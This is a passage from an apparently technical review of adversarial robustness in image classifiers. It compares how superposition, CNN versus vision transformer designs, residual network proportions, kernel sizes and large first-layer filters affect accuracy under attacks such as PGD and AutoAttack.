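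The training rule can also affect adversarial vulnerability when the architecture stays fixed. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks one layer at a time, controlling how far apart each layer placed images of different classes compared with images of the same class. These networks kept more accuracy under the gradient-sign attack than networks with ordinary training. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because a single-step attack can't rule out gradient masking.

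### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation is based on *superposition*, where a network represents features as directions that overlap slightly. A layer with n values has only n perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. Overlapping directions make this possible, but activating one feature then also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

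Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an ordinary image activates three of these with a strength of 1, they change the "cat" reading by at most 0.3. An attacker who activates all 100 with a strength of 0.05 changes it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Small changes add up here as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but with the overlaps in place of the weights.

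Two studies test this idea, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their main experiments differ in what the researchers controlled:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, small artificial networks | Superposition, by making features rarer in the data | Vulnerability generally rose with superposition |
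| Gorton and Lewis, 18-layer ResNets | Robustness, through adversarial training | More robust networks showed signs of less superposition |
| Stevinson and colleagues, small artificial networks | Superposition, through the number of classes per dimension | Robust accuracy fell from 98.7% to 11.1% |
| Stevinson and colleagues, vision transformers | Superposition, through the width of a layer just before the class scores | Robust accuracy stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% |

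In the artificial networks, there is strong evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, but it also changed the data on which they measured vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues used a more direct control. Their networks compressed the evidence for all the classes into a few values, then had to pick the class with the most evidence. When there were as many values as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

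Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes and two values, and 87.2% with ten classes and five values. The number of rival classes therefore can't explain the fragility by itself. The paper also reports that PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction its theory predicts. This is less informative, because in a linear network that direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD is designed to follow.

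The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a ResNet, so they estimated it with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained ResNets, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training changes many things about a network, and any of them might make its values easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks.

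The vision transformers provide the only direct test on photographs, and the result fits the theory poorly. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the class scores from ten values to two on CIFAR-10. The overlaps between classes grew and increasingly predicted how attacks affected the other classes' scores. Clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 57.6%, but accuracy under PGD at 2/255 fell only from 13.8% to 11.5%. They take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't merely a lack of capacity. But giving the classes enough room in this layer also did almost nothing to make the network robust. Superposition in earlier layers might still matter, since the experiment didn't control it. They found similar changes in overlap and attack structure in a 50-layer ResNet, but didn't report its robust accuracy.

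Superposition depends on both architecture and training. The width of a layer is part of the architecture, but the data determines how many features are worth representing and how often they occur together. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, stronger correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, and the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Training also affects how much of the available width a network uses. Without the narrow layer, their vision transformer had 384 values to represent ten classes. It took 29 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in those values with mild weight decay, but only six with strong weight decay.

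## Same training, different architecture

Keeping the training fixed while changing the architecture is harder than the reverse, because a training recipe that suits one architecture can fail on another. A fair comparison uses networks of similar size, measured in weights or computation, trains them on the same data with equally suitable recipes, and tests them with the same strong attack and perturbation limit. Clean accuracy should also be similar, because a network can't be robust on an image it already misclassifies.

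### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. Even its first layer can use information from the whole image. If this ability made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, transformers should be less robust than comparable convolutional networks.

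Early studies found the opposite. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies had compared a ResNet with about 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared a 50-layer ResNet with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights. After ordinary training on ImageNet, both classified about 77% of clean images correctly, and both fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training gave these results:

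| Network | Activation function | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

Switching the ResNet from ReLU to GELU, a smooth alternative that transformers commonly use, was enough to remove the transformer's lead. The two networks still used different training recipes, because neither trained well with the other's. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD when trained with the ResNet's recipe, and the ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

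The nine-point gain from GELU probably overstates how much the activation function matters, because Bai and colleagues used a single gradient step to make their training examples, to save computation. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists a 50-layer ResNet with ReLU that reached 35.0% after standard adversarial training, which uses several steps.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared three designs of similar size. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet, and ViT-S is an ordinary vision transformer. Isotropic ConvNeXt divides the image into patches as a transformer does, but then uses convolutions instead of attention. They also tested each design with a *convolutional stem*, a few small convolutional layers that replace the initial division into patches. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

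| Network | Basic adversarial training | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | 31.7% | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt with stem | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4% | 48.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt with stem | 33.5% | 45.9% |

The full recipe starts from a network that already classifies clean images well, heavily distorts and mixes the training images, and runs for 300 passes through the data instead of 50. It added 11 to 14 points to every design. ConvNeXt led the transformer by 5.3 points with the original designs and basic training, but by only 1.4 points with stems and the full recipe.

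Comparing the hybrid with the transformer is the most direct test of reach, because the hybrid differs mainly in using local convolutions instead of image-wide attention. Under the full recipe, the two were within 0.2 points of each other without the stem, and the transformer was 2.2 points ahead with the stem.

The ranking also depends on the attack's norm. All these networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. When Singh and colleagues attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations instead, the best transformer kept 50.4% accuracy and the best ConvNeXt 48.4%. The stem mattered much more under the ℓ2 attack. In ConvNeXt with basic training, it raised accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with half a point under the ℓ∞ attack.

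Training also explains an apparent advantage of transformers against patches. Bai and colleagues attacked their ordinarily trained networks with four textured patches that could cover up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. When the ResNet trained with CutMix and random distortions, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%. Its receptive fields were the same, so the gain of almost 33 points came entirely from training. The attack uses a fixed set of textures, and a stronger attack might lower all three figures.

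### Where a residual network needs its layers

Most research on adversarial training uses Wide ResNets. The name of each network gives its size, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. The blocks form three stages, and the grid shrinks from one stage to the next. For *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with one to nine blocks in each stage.

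Networks with about 20 million weights differed in accuracy by up to six points under PGD attacks at 8/255, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The five best had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Making the last stage narrower helped about as much as making it shallower, but removing it lowered accuracy by two points.

The researchers attribute the gain to lower sensitivity. They used an attack to estimate the local Lipschitz constant around each test image and found that it fell as the last stage shrank. Narrowing the first stage lowered the constant within that stage but not for the whole network, although their theoretical bound predicts a reduction in both. Like the product of layer norms, this layer-by-layer bound poorly predicted the sensitivity of the whole network.

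The gain was smaller under AutoAttack, where a network with the improved proportions beat an ordinary Wide ResNet of the same size by 0.9 to 1.6 points, depending on the form of adversarial training.

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues extended the search to more than 1,200 networks. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, but beyond a certain point extra depth reduced robustness. They combined this rule with a redesigned block to build a network with 19 million weights. The table compares it with WRN-28-10, which has 37 million weights, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

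| Training | WRN-28-10 | Redesigned network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 51.7% | 54.4% | 2.8 points |
| Longer training with mixed images and averaged weights | 57.5% | 59.4% | 1.9 points |
| Advanced training with 500,000 extra images | 62.8% | 63.7% | 0.9 points |

The Wide ResNets in the last two rows come from other teams, whose training was similar but not identical. Even so, the new architecture seems to help less as training improves, while better training and more data together add 9 to 11 points to either network. Huang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. Their design gained 1.6 points with one common form of adversarial training, but only 0.6 with 500,000 extra images.

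Size alone did little. With basic adversarial training, a Wide ResNet with 267 million weights was only 1.1 points more robust than WRN-28-10.

### Changing one component at a time

Peng and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind on ImageNet. They adversarially trained more than 150 networks, most of them variants of a 50-layer ResNet with close to its 26 million weights. To save time, they trained with a single gradient step and tested with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Some of their single changes had these effects:

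| Change | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| More blocks in the first three stages, only one in the last | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| Later downsampling | 57.1% | 33.1% |
| SiLU, another smooth activation function | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| 7×7 kernels, with 76 million weights | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| Dilation of 2 | 53.0% | 28.4% |

*Later downsampling* removes the max-pooling layer near the input and shrinks the grid in the first stage instead. *Squeeze-and-excitation* averages each channel over the whole grid and scales each channel by a factor computed from these averages. *Dilation* puts gaps between a kernel's weights, so the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel with a dilation of 2 span a 5×5 area.

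Three changes to the network's width each improved robustness, but together they helped less than any one of them alone. Peng and colleagues tested combinations step by step and raised PGD accuracy to 39.9% with about the same number of weights. After standard adversarial training, the resulting network, RobArch-S, reached 44.1% under AutoAttack, nine points more than a ResNet with the same training. This is one of the largest architectural gains from a controlled comparison, but the full training recipe of Singh and colleagues added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt without changing its architecture.

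Other teams don't always find the same effects. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 until they added a skip connection around it. Smooth activation functions usually gave no advantage over ReLU with basic adversarial training, but one of them, SiLU, helped with more advanced training. These findings therefore work better as advice for a particular dataset and training method than as general rules about architecture.

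### Conflicting results on kernel size

Results differ most on kernel size. Huang, Lu and colleagues tried all 64 ways of assigning kernels of 3×3 to 9×9 to the three stages of a Wide ResNet and found no general benefit from larger kernels. Peng and colleagues found that larger kernels gave a gain of more than four points. In Gavrikov's study of padding, changing from 3×3 to 9×9 kernels raised a 20-layer ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.5% to 39.2%.

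The last result comes from networks trained without adversarial examples and tested with perturbations of at most 1/255. At 8/255, these networks did no better than chance, whichever kernels they used. When Gavrikov trained the same networks adversarially and tested them at 8/255, 9×9 kernels raised accuracy only from 36.9% to 37.5%. This agrees with the results for Wide ResNets, which were also trained adversarially and showed little or no benefit.

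The gain on ImageNet is instead explained by the size of the network. A 7×7 kernel has more than five times as many weights as a 3×3 one, and the larger kernels nearly tripled the network's size. Additional weights improve robustness more when they add depth or width. Peng and colleagues later enlarged RobArch-S to about 46 million weights in three ways. Extra depth gave 42.1% accuracy under PGD, extra width 41.4% and 5×5 kernels 41.0%. When they enlarged the deeper version again, extra width raised its accuracy to 43.8%, while 7×7 kernels lowered it to 40.7%.

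Image size may also matter. When Huang, Lu and colleagues enlarged their images to 128×128 pixels, larger kernels began to help, although every network was less robust on the enlarged images than on smaller ones.

### A large first layer without adversarial training

The benefit of large kernels in ordinarily trained networks is the basis of a recent proposal. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, changed only the first layer of a network, to make what they call an *adversarial noise filter*. In a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, they made three changes:

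- They enlarged the kernels from 3×3 to 15×15.
- They increased the number of kernels from 16 to 256.
- They added max-pooling over 5×5 windows, with a stride of 1.

A longer version of the paper, *First line of defense* (2024), gives the accuracy under AutoAttack at several limits. Neither network had adversarial training.

| | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 91.2% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
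| With the filter | 83.3% | 55.2% | 27.1% | 3.0% |

At 8/255, the filtered network's accuracy was also 0.0%. Suresh and colleagues report that the filtered network beats an adversarially trained ResNet, which kept 36.5% accuracy at 1/255. But that ResNet had been trained for perturbations of 8/255, which lowered its clean accuracy to 70.3%. A comparison at 8/255 would favor the ResNet, because Gavrikov's adversarially trained ResNets of the same depth kept about 37% accuracy there.

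The evidence on gradient masking is mostly reassuring but incomplete. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy more than PGD did, as expected. Accuracy also fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew, whereas a network with badly masked gradients often appears to withstand even large perturbations. However, 40 steps of PGD at 1/255 lowered accuracy slightly less than the single-step gradient-sign attack did. This could be a sign of masking, or the network could simply be nearly linear over such a small distance. The researchers report no adaptive attack, such as one that replaces the max-pooling with a smoother operation while computing gradients, so the 55.2% is an upper bound.

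Under PGD at 1/255, max-pooling alone raised accuracy from 27.2% to 45.4%, and larger kernels alone raised it to 45.5%. Adding more kernels had little effect alone, but combining more kernels with max-pooling raised PGD accuracy to 49.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. With all three changes, PGD accuracy was 59.9%. In VGG16, which was also tested, the larger kernels also downsampled the image, shrinking the first layer's output from 32×32 to 20×20 positions, so the effect of kernel size isn't fully isolated, at least in that network.

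The paper also found that the filter removes much of the high-frequency part of a perturbation. This may be why large kernels add so little after adversarial training, which already shifts networks towards lower frequencies.

On ImageNet, the filter gave no useful robustness without adversarial training. With single-step adversarial training, a 50-layer ResNet reached 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with the filter and 1.1% without it. This gap probably exaggerates the filter's effect. The ResNet without the filter still had 42.4% accuracy under the single-step attack, so its near-total failure under AutoAttack looks like the collapse that single-step training often causes.

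### Leaderboards and the size of architectural gains

Scale and data contribute more to the robustness of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks than unusual structure does. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy with a Wide ResNet. A plain Wide ResNet also leads the CIFAR-100 table on RobustBench, with 42.66% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 after training on 50 million synthetic images.

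Redesigned and ordinary networks can score almost the same when both have extra data. In an older CIFAR-10 table, reproduced in *Initial Query* on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the redesigned network of Huang, Lu and colleagues reached 65.79% and an ordinary Wide ResNet reached 65.87%.

Convolutional networks and transformers both do well on ImageNet. The best network of Singh and colleagues, a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, set a record robust accuracy of 56.3% at 4/255 in 2023. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses adversarially trained versions of a large ConvNeXt and a large Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. In February 2025, the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench included both of these, a smaller version of each, and three models built on the large ones.

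Researchers continue to report that new components improve robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes one that raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by five points, under a group of attacks less demanding than AutoAttack. Such gains need to be tested with attacks adapted to the new component. MeanSparse, a component listed on RobustBench, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.66% to 44.78%, but an attack that used a substitute for the component when computing gradients lowered the figure to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's.

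Most of the architectural gains in these studies are between one and five points, and the largest reliable one is about nine. Better training recipes and more data typically add around ten points to a network that already has adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a larger difference than either the architectural changes or these improvements to training.

### Reach and robustness to dense perturbations

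In these comparisons between networks of similar training and size, wider reach mostly doesn't lower robust accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that it makes networks more vulnerable to dense perturbations. Image-wide attention did as well as or better than local convolution in the otherwise similar designs of Singh and colleagues. In the filtered ResNet, each first-layer output depends on 19×19 pixels instead of 3×3, yet the network is much more robust to very small perturbations. Squeeze-and-excitation makes the scaling of every channel depend on the whole grid, and it raised robustness on ImageNet.

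The main evidence on the other side comes from dilation, which widens receptive fields without adding weights. Dilation lowered PGD accuracy from 30.4% to 28.4%, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a wider receptive field helps the attacker. But it lowered clean accuracy by even more. With or without dilation, about 54% of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack were still classified correctly under attack. Dilation therefore seems to have made the network worse at recognising objects in general, with little effect on how easily an attacker could change a correct answer.

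These results show that the width of the region a unit can draw on doesn't, by itself, predict how robust a network will be to dense perturbations. They don't rule out that some forms of long-range influence are harmful, because none of the studies measured effective receptive fields, and a transformer that can draw on the whole image may still rely mostly on nearby patches.
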